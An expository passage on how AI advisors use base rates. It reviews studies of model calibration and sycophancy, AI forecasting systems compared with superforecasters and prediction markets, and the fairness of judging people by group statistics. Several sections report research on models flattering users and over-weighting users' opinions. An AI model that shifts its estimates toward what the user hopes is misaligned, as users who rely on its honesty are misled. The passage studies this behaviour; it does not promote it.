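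Shao and colleagues could check the size of each adjustment because their puzzles had exact answers. In each puzzle, two sources made three reports each, and each report had a 65 percent chance of being right. The prompt gave the prior probability and stated exactly how closely related the reports from one source were. Claude Opus 5.5 came within a tenth of a percentage point of the correct probability in all but two of the 2,976 puzzles, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one.

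The cheaper models, which had step-by-step reasoning turned off, did worse. Three reports from a source should have counted as one when they shared the same errors and so always agreed, but Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as 2.9. GPT-6 Luna made the opposite mistake by relying too much on the prior, which it repeated unchanged in about half of its answers.

One remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once, but this can do harm when the reports are independent. Opus 5.5 and Sol followed the instruction perfectly and so ignored four of the six reports, which in that case worsened their expected Brier scores by 0.044. Haiku's score worsened by 0.030 when the reports were independent and improved by 0.030 when they shared all their errors. A safer instruction is to tell the model that copies add nothing, that separate reports from one source may add something, and that it should avoid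 counting them too much or too little. This did almost no harm to any of the four models, though in some cases it helped less than the stricter instruction.

A founder's advisor won't know the correlation between three friends' opinions. When Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words and withheld some of the numbers, Opus 5.5 matched the original answers in 319 of 998 puzzles and Sol in 435, although both had matched all 998 with the full information. The original answers depended on the withheld figures, so the lower scores don't show that the models reasoned badly. But we can learn little from their near-perfect results about how well they would estimate dependence themselves.

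### When the user's opinion is part of the evidence

The founder in our example also believes that the restaurant will succeed. This belief is evidence, but its value depends on how often founders of failing restaurants believe the same thing. Suppose 98 percent of founders whose restaurants will succeed believe it, as do 90 percent of those whose restaurants will fail. The belief then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 and raises the chance of success from 10 to 11 percent. Doubt is more informative because only 2 percent of founders who will succeed express it, compared with 10 percent of those who will fail. A doubtful founder's chance of success therefore falls to about 2 percent.

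An advisor that moves further toward the user's opinion than this is flattering the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Sycophancy is hard to measure because an advisor that changes its estimate after hearing an opinion may be responding reasonably to evidence. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separate flattery from reasonable updating by asking a model for the same probability in three ways. One prompt contains no opinion, another says that a named stranger expects the outcome, and the third says that the user expects it. They use the change caused by the stranger's opinion to estimate what any opinion is worth as evidence, and count any further change for the user as flattery.

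They used this method on predictions of how conversations would end and on judgments of whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. In the basic version of the test, the extra effect of the user's opinion equaled a likelihood ratio of about 1.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.08 for GPT-4o mini. Either would raise an estimate of 25 percent to only 26 percent. The ratio was 1.9 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which would raise the estimate to 38 percent. It was 3.2 for the 1-billion-parameter version, so the user's opinion counted for slightly more than the advance sales do in our example.

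The comparison with a stranger is fair if the user knows no more than the stranger does, which is a reasonable assumption for these tasks. It would be less fair to a founder, who knows far more about the restaurant but also has more reason to be hopeful.

Atwell and colleagues also asked each model for its prior and for how likely the evidence was under each outcome, then used Bayes' rule to work out what its answer should have been. Agreeing with the user generally made the error larger when the model's estimate was too high and usually made it smaller when the estimate was too low, though that improvement was accidental. Suppose an advisor should say 25 percent after hearing about the advance sales but adjusts too little and says 15. If the founder's enthusiasm then pushes the estimate to 22, it is more accurate, but the same enthusiasm would have raised the estimate even if there had been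 no advance sales.

Much of what looks like flattery in newer models seems to be a general tendency to give too much weight to whatever the prompt contains. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude 5 models (Opus and Sonnet) on exam questions that the models could answer correctly. The researchers added a claim supporting a wrong answer and varied its source. The models followed an apparently credible source far more often than the user, and followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. They deferred to the user about as much when only an independent grader would see the answer. The user still had some special influence, since the models followed the user somewhat more than a neutral third party.

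Flattery can also lead to double counting. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a flattering advisor as one that selects which evidence to show, just as the hopeful founder selected what to tell the advisor. If the advisor mentions only successful noodle bars, the founder becomes more confident. If the advisor later treats that confidence as new evidence, it counts the founder's original optimism twice.

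### Finding out what only the user knows

An advisor that discounts everything a user says will also lose useful information. A founder may know that the restaurant next door is about to close or that the head cook plans to leave, and no table of survival rates includes either fact. The bail judges who beat the algorithm apparently did so by using information it lacked.

Language models can make this mistake too. Ma, Zou and colleagues gave four small open models a note that could correct a wrong answer (*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, 2026). On average, all four corrected themselves less often when the note was presented as the user's own view than when it appeared as a reference. For Qwen3 8B, the share of wrong answers corrected fell from 54 to 40 percent. Discouraging flattery can make this worse. In one test, training Llama 3.1 8B to withstand pressure from users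 reduced how often it gave in by 33 percentage points, but also reduced how often it used good evidence by about 50 points.

Shapira and colleagues found the same trade-off between larger models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27 percent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted them 78 and 98 percent of the time, respectively. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 must have rejected many good ones and Sonnet 5 must have accepted many bad ones, which means neither model was good at telling them apart.

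An advisor can often do better by asking for the facts behind an opinion. These questions would suit the founder:

| Question | What the answer can reveal |
|---|---|
| What do you know about this place that public figures wouldn't show? | Facts missing from the base rate |
| Did you see this yourself, or did someone tell you? | How reliable the report is |
| How many people did you offer the meals to, and how many buyers were friends? | Whether a failing restaurant could have sold as many |
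| Where did each of these people get their information? | Whether several reports share an origin |
| What is the strongest reason this could fail? | Unfavorable facts the founder left out |

The advisor should ask about the lease, the costs and the competition whether or not the founder's story sounds good. If it asked hard questions only about discouraging stories, its choice of questions would favor the hopeful ones.

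Suppose the founder says that everyone in the neighborhood wants a noodle bar. The advisor asks who said so and learns that three neighbors were repeating one social media post, so their comments count roughly as one. When the advisor asks what public statistics wouldn't show, the founder mentions that an office for 800 people will open across the street in the spring. If such an office is twice as common near restaurants that succeed as near those that fail, and is unrelated to the advance sales, the office and the advance sales together raise the chance of success from 10 to 40 percent. The founder hadn't thought to mention the office before, and the advisor may be able to confirm it in the town's planning records.

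## Does research into the case make AI forecasters better than the base rate?

An advisor can also research the case instead of relying on what the user mentions. AI systems in forecasting tournaments do this on a large scale, and we can check how much it helps once the outcomes are known. Research helps when it turns up facts that the starting figure doesn't already reflect. The best systems now forecast about as well as the best people. But when the starting figure is a price from a prediction market, most systems would do at least as well by repeating that price.

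### How an AI forecasting system works

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. The system gives each question to ten separate language-model agents. Each agent runs its own searches, using the results of one to choose the next, and then states a probability. A supervising agent compares the ten explanations and runs more searches to settle any disagreements, often by looking up a base rate or checking a fact. The supervisor's revised forecast replaces the average of the ten only if the supervisor is highly confident in the change.

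Other systems follow a similar pattern. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a system from the company Cassi AI first generates sub-questions and search queries, then filters the results for relevance and recency. For the North Korean missile question, the sub-questions might include what the base rate of launches is and whether the country has announced a test. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyzes their reasoning to produce the final forecast.

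The table shows how the Bridgewater system's Brier score improved with each step on 498 questions. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.1110 on the same questions.

| Version of the system | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Search, one forecast | 0.1182 |
| Search, average of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| Supervising agent added | 0.1125 |
| Final correction added | 0.1076 |

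Averaging helps because a single agent may miss an important fact or use the wrong base rate. When a model read the ten forecasts and chose a final number without any new searches, its number scored worse than the plain average because the model overweighted outliers.

The final correction is for hedging. Alur and colleagues found that language models often forecast something like 60 percent when the evidence supports 85, so the system raises the odds to the power of 1.73, which turns 60 percent into 67. But the formula pushes forecasts away from 50 percent, like the extremizing in the Good Judgment Project, and it would turn a correct 25 percent for the restaurant with advance sales into 13 percent. An advisor should use it only if its past forecasts have been too close to 50 percent.

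### What search adds

Search matters most when there is recent news about the case. In one prediction market, traders bet on whether xAI would release its Grok 4 model before the end of 2025. On June 27, Elon Musk announced that the release would come just after July 4, and the market's estimate jumped to between 95 and 99 percent. A base rate drawn from past releases could not have included this announcement, and a language model whose training ended before June 27 could have learned of it only by searching.

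Alur and colleagues tested an AI forecaster with and without search on markets that were still open in August 2025. On the 64 that closed by August 26, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without (lower is better). Answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, so the version without search must often have been confident and wrong.

This is strong evidence that an advisor needs current facts, but it doesn't measure how much research improves on a good base rate, because the version without search wasn't simply giving a base rate. If about 11 percent of those markets had resolved yes, an advisor that answered 11 percent every time would have matched the system's score.

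Another problem with testing on settled questions is that a search may turn up the answer. For example, a search for analysis of Google's share price can return an article written after the date in the question. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65 percent of their system's search results leaked later information. When the most suspect questions were scored as though the system had answered 50 percent, its overall score changed only from 0.1159 to 0.1166, so leaks probably explain little of its success.

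Forecasting tournaments also suggest that thorough research helps. *FutureEval*, from the online forecasting platform Metaculus, describes a series of tournaments on the platform for AI forecasters, or bots. Winning bots used about 1.7 research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others. Searching repeatedly, with each search building on the last, tended to work better than searching once. Developers who added more sources may also have built better bots in other ways, so the extra sources may not fully explain why those bots won.

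### How AI compares with the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 it reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction 41 percent of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The systems may still differ from the superforecasters in accuracy, but these data aren't enough to establish a difference.

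A week later, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, published a rebuttal, *Not So Fast*. The company pointed out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, so the benchmark compares AI systems that keep improving with people who answered once, two years ago. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although the Good Judgment Project had shown that teams do better.

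The institute had already conceded part of this. In its announcement, it warned that the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time, and it promised a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026. The extrapolation is needed because the people and the newer systems answered different questions. On questions taken from prediction markets, the institute adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market's Brier score. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether the superforecasters had received an unusually favorable mix of these questions. Correcting for the mix changed their score by only 0.0006, so the mix doesn't explain the result. This check doesn't address the complaint about teamwork.

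Metaculus offers a more current comparison because its professional forecasters and the bots answer the same new questions at the same time. Good Judgment cited these tournaments because the professionals had always won by a large margin, but the results published since then have been much closer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94 percent of the time.

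On a yes-or-no question, a team that gives 41 percent to something that happens loses by about 20 points to a team that gives it 50 percent. The bots lost by an average of 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Nine of the ten individual professionals beat every bot in the spring, but in the summer professionals took only the top four places. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08 points, so averaging forecasts works much better with a few good forecasters than with all of them.

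Some people who doubted AI forecasters have changed their minds. De Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but a year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), thought they were close. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus results support the new view.

### Data series and one-off events

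Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent incidents, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Past data help a lot with the first kind. For example, an advisor can estimate whether a share price will be higher in a month by counting how often it has risen over past months. Questions of the second kind more often concern events that happen once, such as a particular company going public.

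AI systems matched the superforecasters on data questions by May 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that an AI system had ranked above the superforecasters on market questions for the first time. The institute suggests that language models have an advantage on data questions because they are good at looking up data and working out base rates.

Fewer systems seem to have learned to judge one-off events than to use base rates, even though the delay between the two was only two months. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard for data questions, but only Cassi's and one anonymous entry did on market questions. Metaculus reports a similar pattern in its spring 2026 tournament, where the bots beat the professionals by 3.47 points on numerical questions but lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions, though there were only 21 numerical questions.

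The two kinds of question overlap more than their names suggest. Good Judgment notes that the market questions include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which forecasters can largely answer from climate records. ForecastBench also shows forecasters the market's current estimate for each market question, so a system can score well on one-off events by copying that estimate.

Users often ask an advisor what will happen if they make a certain choice. A founder might ask how opening a restaurant near the station would change its chance of success. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement and think the systems are still behind top superforecasters. Comparing success rates by location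 isn't enough to answer the founder's question either. If restaurants near stations succeed more often, it may be because richer founders can afford the rent, in which case opening there would improve this founder's chances by less than the difference in success rates.

### Starting from a market price

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. If that amount is $1, a price of 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30 percent. An advisor can start from this figure, which reflects base rates and public news as far as traders have taken them into account. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were biased in some of the areas with the most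 serious consequences.

A market price already reflects the evidence traders have taken into account, so adjusting the price for that evidence counts it twice. Suppose the price is 30 percent and an advisor finds an article with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the article is too new for traders to have read, the odds should rise from 3:7 to 6:7, a probability of 46 percent. If traders have already taken it into account, the estimate should stay at 30 percent.

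Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench forecasters with the market price. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than the market, and none demonstrably beat it once Dominus allowed for the few in such a large group that would look good by luck.

That comparison is a little harsh because it uses the price on the day the forecast was due. The price supplied with the question was ten days older and slightly less accurate (a Brier score of 0.084 instead of 0.077), so forecasters who copied it would also have fallen short. The institute uses the newer price because systems with search tools could look it up. Still, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than the supplied price.

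Two forecasters probably did beat the market. Cassi's system scored 0.022 better than the later price (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median scored 0.017 better (p = 0.017). Others had singled out both before Dominus ran the tests, so they are less likely to be just the luckiest of 527.

Adjusting a good starting figure can make it worse, and the benchmark's own simple models did this on average with the market price. Dominus uses an index on which higher is better and answering 50 percent to everything scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but repeating the price would have scored 70.9. They may have double counted news already reflected in the price, and random variation in their answers may also have lowered their score.

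Some of the best systems stay very close to the market price. One anonymous system near the top of the leaderboard put 67 percent of its forecasts within half a percentage point of the market's estimate. Dominus warns that this doesn't prove the system copied the market, because an independent forecaster could reach the same figure. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one of them wrote that the market's 36 percent seemed about right.

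### Adding research to the price

A system can be less accurate than the market and still add information that the market price lacks. Alur and colleagues tested this on 322 actively traded markets, making forecasts on five dates for each. The market scored 0.111 and the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126, where lower is better. A weighted average of the two, with about two thirds of the weight on the market, scored 0.106. If the market says 60 percent and the system says 30 percent, this average gives 50 percent.

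The improvement over the market is only about 4 percent, but traders had money at stake and had presumably read much of the same news. Based on the data, the best weight for the system could be anywhere from 12 to 47 percent, and it would be lower for a less accurate system. Combining the system with the market is similar to the advice to give equal weight to a statistical model and a manager, except that here past results determine the weights.

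The results differed on 76 easier market questions from ForecastBench. The table shows the system's Brier scores with and without search, and with and without the market price. The market price alone scored 0.096.

| | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Without the market price | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| With the market price | 0.103 | 0.075 |

A model that saw the price but couldn't search made less accurate forecasts than the price itself, as Dominus found with the benchmark's own models. With search, the system was more accurate than the price even without seeing it, and it improved further when it saw the price. Searching helped slightly less when the system saw the price (0.028, down from 0.031), presumably because the price already reflected some of what the searches found. Averaging the best version's forecasts with the price didn't improve them, probably because the system had already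 used the price.

An advisor that relies entirely on market prices can't detect when the market is wrong. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. Its explanations referred to heavy reliance on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100 percent chance, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but this is only one success for the superforecasters.

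Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives a broader comparison, covering 16 races. Superforecasters' probabilities from the day before the election scored 0.086, while prices on the prediction market Polymarket scored 0.101 (lower is better). These scores assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count wasn't finished, but the superforecasters would also lead if the Republican won. About three quarters of the gap comes from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, where the superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than the market did and the Democrat won. A single national shift toward the Democrats could explain all three results.

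### When the forecaster designed the project

In the tournaments, researching a question also means finding the latest news, so it is hard to tell how much knowing a case well helps on its own. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) separated the two effects by having AI agents forecast the results of experiments the agents had designed themselves.

Six models each received seven recent papers about language technology and their code. For each paper, a model working as a research agent could search the literature before proposing five small experiments. It set a threshold for each experiment's result and estimated the probability that the result would pass it. Each model did this once as a single researcher and once as a team of several copies. A separate AI system then tried to run all 415 experiments. Kanke also asked a fresh copy of the same model to make the same forecasts. This outside reader saw the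 paper and the descriptions of the five experiments, but not the code or the agent's reasoning, and it couldn't search the literature.

About 37 percent of the experiments passed their thresholds. A reference forecast that gave each experiment the pass rate from the other six papers had a Brier score of 0.240. The agents scored 0.192, a fifth better, so facts about the individual experiments helped a good deal.

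Some of that improvement was available from a better reference class. GPT-6 Astra set demanding thresholds and only 20 percent of its experiments passed, while 55 percent of Claude Fable 5.1's did. A forecaster that knew each model's pass rate and nothing else would have scored about 0.218, almost halfway from the reference forecast to the agents. (Nobody knew those rates in advance, so this is somewhat generous to the base rate.)

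The agents' extra research added little that Kanke could measure. The agents scored 0.006 better than the outside readers, with a margin of error running from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. The research may not have helped, or it may have accounted for as much as two fifths of the agents' advantage over the reference forecast, and seven papers are too few to narrow this down.

The study's design may also have hidden some of the benefit. Each description had to be complete enough for another system to run the experiment, so the agents had to pass on much of what they had learned. Similarly, someone who had worked on a restaurant's business plan for months would probably have a larger advantage over an outsider who had read a two-sentence description than over one who had read the complete plan.

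Four of the models overestimated how often the experiments they designed would pass, as people often do with their own, but Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 underestimated how often theirs would.

The average forecast of six outside readers, one from each model, scored 0.179, better than the agents' 0.192. This doesn't simply show that outside readers forecast better than agents, because the agents' figure includes the weaker models' forecasts, and GPT-6 Astra alone scored 0.179 as an outside reader. But an advisor seldom knows beforehand which model will be best on a new kind of question. Once it has a full description of the founder's plan, it may gain more by asking several strong models for separate forecasts than by doing another round of research itself.

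## Is it fair to judge a person by the statistics of a group?

A base rate is worth using if it makes an estimate more accurate, but even an accurate estimate about a person may be unfair to use against them. Few people object when a doctor considers a patient's age and sex before reading a mammogram. But suppose a landlord asks a chatbot whether an applicant will pay the rent, and the chatbot answers with the share of tenants from the applicant's neighborhood who fell behind. Both cases apply group statistics to an individual in the same way, but the applicant could be refused an apartment because of what other people did.

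People can easily confuse whether a statistic is accurate with whether it is fair to use. They may want to argue that a statistic they find unfair must also be wrong, or assume that an accurate one must be fair. Occasionally, accuracy does decide whether to use the statistic. If a landlord has ten years of an applicant's own payment records, the neighborhood's rate of missed payments adds almost no information, so there is almost no benefit to weigh against the unfairness.

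### Twenty-four guilty prisoners out of twenty-five

The law professor Charles Nesson invented a case in which the statistic is beyond dispute. In Shaviro's retelling, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, 25 prisoners are in an enclosed yard, and 24 of them together murder a guard while the other hides in a shed. Nobody can tell which prisoner hid, so each is 96 percent likely to be guilty, yet few people would convict one picked at random.

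Civil courts need much less certainty than criminal courts, normally just over 50 percent, but they are still reluctant to rely on statistics alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes a puzzle modeled on a real case from 1945. A bus hits someone, and the only evidence about its owner is that one company runs 80 percent of the town's buses. Most people think the victim shouldn't win on that figure alone. But *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) points out that the law readily accepts an eyewitness who is only about 70 percent reliable.

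Ignoring base rates altogether would also cause errors. In the taxicab problem, a court that heard only the witness would probably hold the Blue company liable, although the city has so few Blue cabs that the one in the accident was more likely Green.

### Why not convict on the number?

Enoch and Fisher argue in *Sense and “sensitivity”* (2015) that evidence should be sensitive, meaning that it should depend on the facts it is meant to prove. If this prisoner had been in the shed, a witness to the attack would probably have said something different, but the figure of 96 percent would have been the same.

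But an innocent defendant has more reason to care about the number of wrong verdicts than about sensitivity. A court that trusts a case resting on a 70 percent probability and rejects one resting on 80 percent will make more mistakes. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher saw this problem. In a later article, *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, they recall that in 2012 they began to explain people's intuitions but denied that their explanation could vindicate the law. Krauss (2022) also argues that such reasons don't show that statistical evidence is insufficient.

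A related argument is that the statistic has a likelihood ratio of 1, because the prosecutor could present it against any prisoner in the yard, guilty or innocent. That is true if one starts with the 25 prisoners in the yard. But suppose one starts with all the prisoners in a prison of 1,000. The prior odds that any one of them took part are then 24 to 976. All 24 attackers were in the yard, compared with 1 of the 976 innocent prisoners, so being there has a likelihood ratio of 976 and raises the odds to 24 to 1, which is again 96 percent. Whether the figure counts as a base rate or as evidence depends on which group one starts with, so this distinction can't explain why using the figure is unfair.

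Other explanations concern incentives. If a court convicts everyone who was in the yard, a prisoner gains nothing by hiding in the shed. If the court relies instead on a witness who is right 70 percent of the time, joining the attack raises a prisoner's chance of conviction from 30 to 70 percent. If courts decided by market share, a bus company with 80 percent of the market would pay for every unexplained accident, and its smaller rival would pay for none and have less reason to drive carefully.

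But acquitting all 25 prisoners gives them no reason to hide either, and it gives them a reason to attack in large groups. People also feel the unease where no incentives are involved, as when they hesitate to say they know that a lottery ticket will lose, however large the lottery. And in the bus case, a court could fix the incentives and still use the statistic. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed liability in proportion to market share because nobody could tell which company had made the drug that harmed a particular patient. Proportional liability works for money damages but not for a murder conviction.

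A third approach is to consider who bears the risk of error. If the court convicts all 25 prisoners, it is certain to convict the innocent one. A witness who is right 96 percent of the time would have only a 4 percent chance of wrongly accusing that prisoner. This seems to me a real difference between the two kinds of evidence, but it doesn't explain the original intuition. If the court picks one prisoner at random and convicts only that one, the innocent prisoner's risk is 1 in 25, which is also 4 percent, and the conviction still seems wrong.

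Some legal scholars distrust any case that rests only on a statistic, because a conscientious investigation would normally have found more evidence. This makes sense in the bus case, since the victim could have looked for a timetable or a damaged bumper, but in the prison yard case there is no more evidence to find.

### Individual evidence is statistical too

The most serious challenge to all these explanations is that ordinary evidence also relies on groups. An eyewitness who describes the attacker's face puts the defendant in the group of people with such a face. We trust the witness because similar witnesses have often been right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the suggestion that courts prefer testimony mainly out of habit, since Anglo-American trials have long depended on honest witnesses.

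I would not go that far, since a witness's report at least depends on something this defendant did. But the argument does make the difference between the two kinds of evidence a matter of degree, as a drug case shows. In 1991, customs officers caught Charles Shonubi at a New York airport with 427.4 grams of heroin. He had made seven earlier trips, and a longer sentence depended on how much heroin they had involved. The prosecution's expert combined the number of trips Shonubi had made with the amounts seized from 117 other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport, and calculated a 99 percent chance that Shonubi had carried at least 2,090 grams on the seven trips, or about 300 grams a trip.

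Group statistics do the most harm when they set the prior for a whole trial. Suppose the evidence against each of two defendants has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. If the first defendant's group gets a prior of 1 in 100 and the second's gets 1 in 1,000, their probabilities of guilt are 91 percent and 50 percent. An innocent member of the first group therefore runs a greater risk of conviction on the same evidence. If the priors come from arrest records, the difference between the groups may partly reflect where the police were looking.

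### Can a belief wrong someone?

In 1995, the Black historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at a private club in Washington. A white woman there handed him a coat check and asked for her coat. If most of the Black people in the club worked there, the statistics may have supported her assumption that he did too. Did she do anything wrong by making that assumption, before she spoke?

The philosopher Rima Basu argues that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, and that a belief that might do so needs more evidence than usual to be justified. Philosophers call this moral encroachment. Sarah Moss similarly argues that people who judge someone from statistics often have a moral duty to keep in mind that the person could be an exception. While that possibility remains open, they don't know the conclusion, however probable it is. Moss also applies the idea to courts. On her account,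 a guilty verdict requires knowledge, which the 96 percent figure doesn't provide.

Critics reply that this confuses belief with action. Only evidence can make a belief more or less probable, and the moral stakes determine how probable it must be before one acts on it. Suppose that insulting a guest is 20 times as bad as the small delay of asking "Do you work here?" Then one should ask unless one is more than 95 percent sure that the person works there. Someone who is 90 percent sure should ask, but doesn't have to lower that estimate to justify asking.

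Basu could answer that people care what others think of them, even if nobody acts on it. But I think the critics are right about an AI advisor's probability estimates. If the advisor lowered its estimate whenever a conclusion was unwelcome, its estimates would no longer be calibrated, and nobody could tell which ones it had adjusted. Stating an estimate is an action, though, so the advisor may reasonably refuse to tell the landlord how a neighborhood's tenants behave, or suggest that he or she ask for the applicant's payment records instead.

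### Condemning an inference that one also makes

Many people who use group statistics disapprove when someone else does. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, studied this with questions about a man and a woman who had each performed surgery. Nurses perform some minor surgery, so having performed surgery doesn't prove that someone is a doctor. Suppose one of the two is a doctor and the other a nurse, the man has a 70 percent chance of being the doctor, and doctors are four times as likely as nurses to have performed surgery. Learning that the man performed surgery raises his chance to 90 percent, while learning instead that the woman did raises hers from 30 to 63 percent.

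Cao and colleagues asked people to estimate these probabilities, and their answers were close to what Bayes' rule required from their own assumptions. In the surgery questions, which 294 people answered, the average estimate was 86 percent for a man and 78 percent for a woman. But in another experiment, 93 percent of 199 people said that a man and a woman who had both performed surgery were equally likely to be doctors. They also gave low ratings for fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence to someone who thought the man was more likely to be a doctor.

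In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji repeated the experiments in more than 5,000 trials with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table combines results from two of the experiments. In one, participants could share up to 30 cents with the speaker, which was real money for the people and imaginary for the models.

| Who judged | Said "equally likely" | Average rating of a speaker who favored the man (1 to 7) | Gave that speaker | Gave a speaker who said "equally likely" |
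|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 2.3 | 4 cents | 10 cents |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 1.8 | 14 cents | 15 cents |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 1.0 | 0 cents | 15 cents |

In the crucial experiment, the same participants did both tasks. First, 348 people estimated the chance that someone who had talked to air traffic control was the pilot rather than the flight attendant. They averaged 90 percent for a man and 68 percent for a woman. After some trivia questions, they judged the speaker in the surgery example, giving an average rating of 3.3, below the neutral 4. Even the participants who judged the speaker most harshly had given the man better odds than the woman of being the pilot. Each model went through the same procedure 840 times. GPT-4o's median rating was 2 on every scale, and Claude's was 1, the lowest possible.

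The people who seem hypocritical here may have been judging the speaker's motives. Cao and colleagues point out that a sexist and a statistician could make the same remark, and that listeners may think sexists are more common. Suppose one person in five is sexist, and 60 percent of sexists but 5 percent of other people would make the remark. Then the speaker is 75 percent likely to be sexist, even though the remark is correct. That could justify a low rating for fairness, but not for accuracy.

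The format probably mattered as well. Each person estimated the final probability for only a man or only a woman, while the question about the speaker put the two side by side, which makes unequal treatment obvious. The participants were online workers, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. People disapproved strongly when the remark concerned doctors and also disapproved when it concerned pilots, but they were close to neutral for butchers, firefighters or construction workers. The models condemned the remark for those jobs too.

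A more serious problem with the case against the models is that their low accuracy rating was consistent with their own assumptions. In at least 99 percent of trials in the surgery task, they put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero. If that were true, anyone who had performed surgery would certainly be a doctor, so the man and the woman would be equally likely to be one, and the speaker would be wrong. The models' mistake was their assumption about nurses. They also didn't fully apply it, since Claude often put the chance that the person was a doctor at about 95 percent instead of 100.

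The large number of trials shows how reliably two models gave these answers, but 840 runs of one model are not comparable to answers from 840 people. Both models are also well behind current ones, so we can't infer from the results how a chatbot would respond today.

### What courts and legislators allow

The best-known ruling on risk scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored as high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment.

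Loomis argued that this violated his right to an individualized sentence based on accurate information, because the score came from group data and the company kept its formula secret. According to its own guide, the tool predicts the behavior of groups, not individuals. A young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failing supervision can score medium or high for risk of violence without ever committing a violent offense.

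The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. They must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report that gives judges a score must also carry warnings that the formula is secret, that the score identifies high-risk groups, not individuals, that some studies suggest it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk, and that nobody had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's population.

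These limits are hard to apply. If a score may only support a conclusion that other factors already justify, it can't change the outcome without becoming the deciding factor. The score also isn't independent support, because COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, which the judge had already considered. The court trusted judges to disregard a score that doesn't fit the person, but most of the bail judges described earlier made worse predictions when they departed from an algorithm.

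Loomis also objected that the tool took gender into account. The court replied that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored gender would misjudge both. It ruled only on due process, because Loomis had not claimed a violation of equal protection. An equal protection claim succeeded in *Craig v. Boren* (1976), when the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. About 2 percent of young men had been arrested for drunk driving, 11 times the rate of 0.18 percent for young women, but the law restricted all young men because of that 2 percent.

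The European Union goes further than Wisconsin. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or on personality traits. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behavior. The Act's preamble says the presumption of innocence requires judging people on their actual behavior, and it lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car among the characteristics that can't justify such a prediction by themselves.

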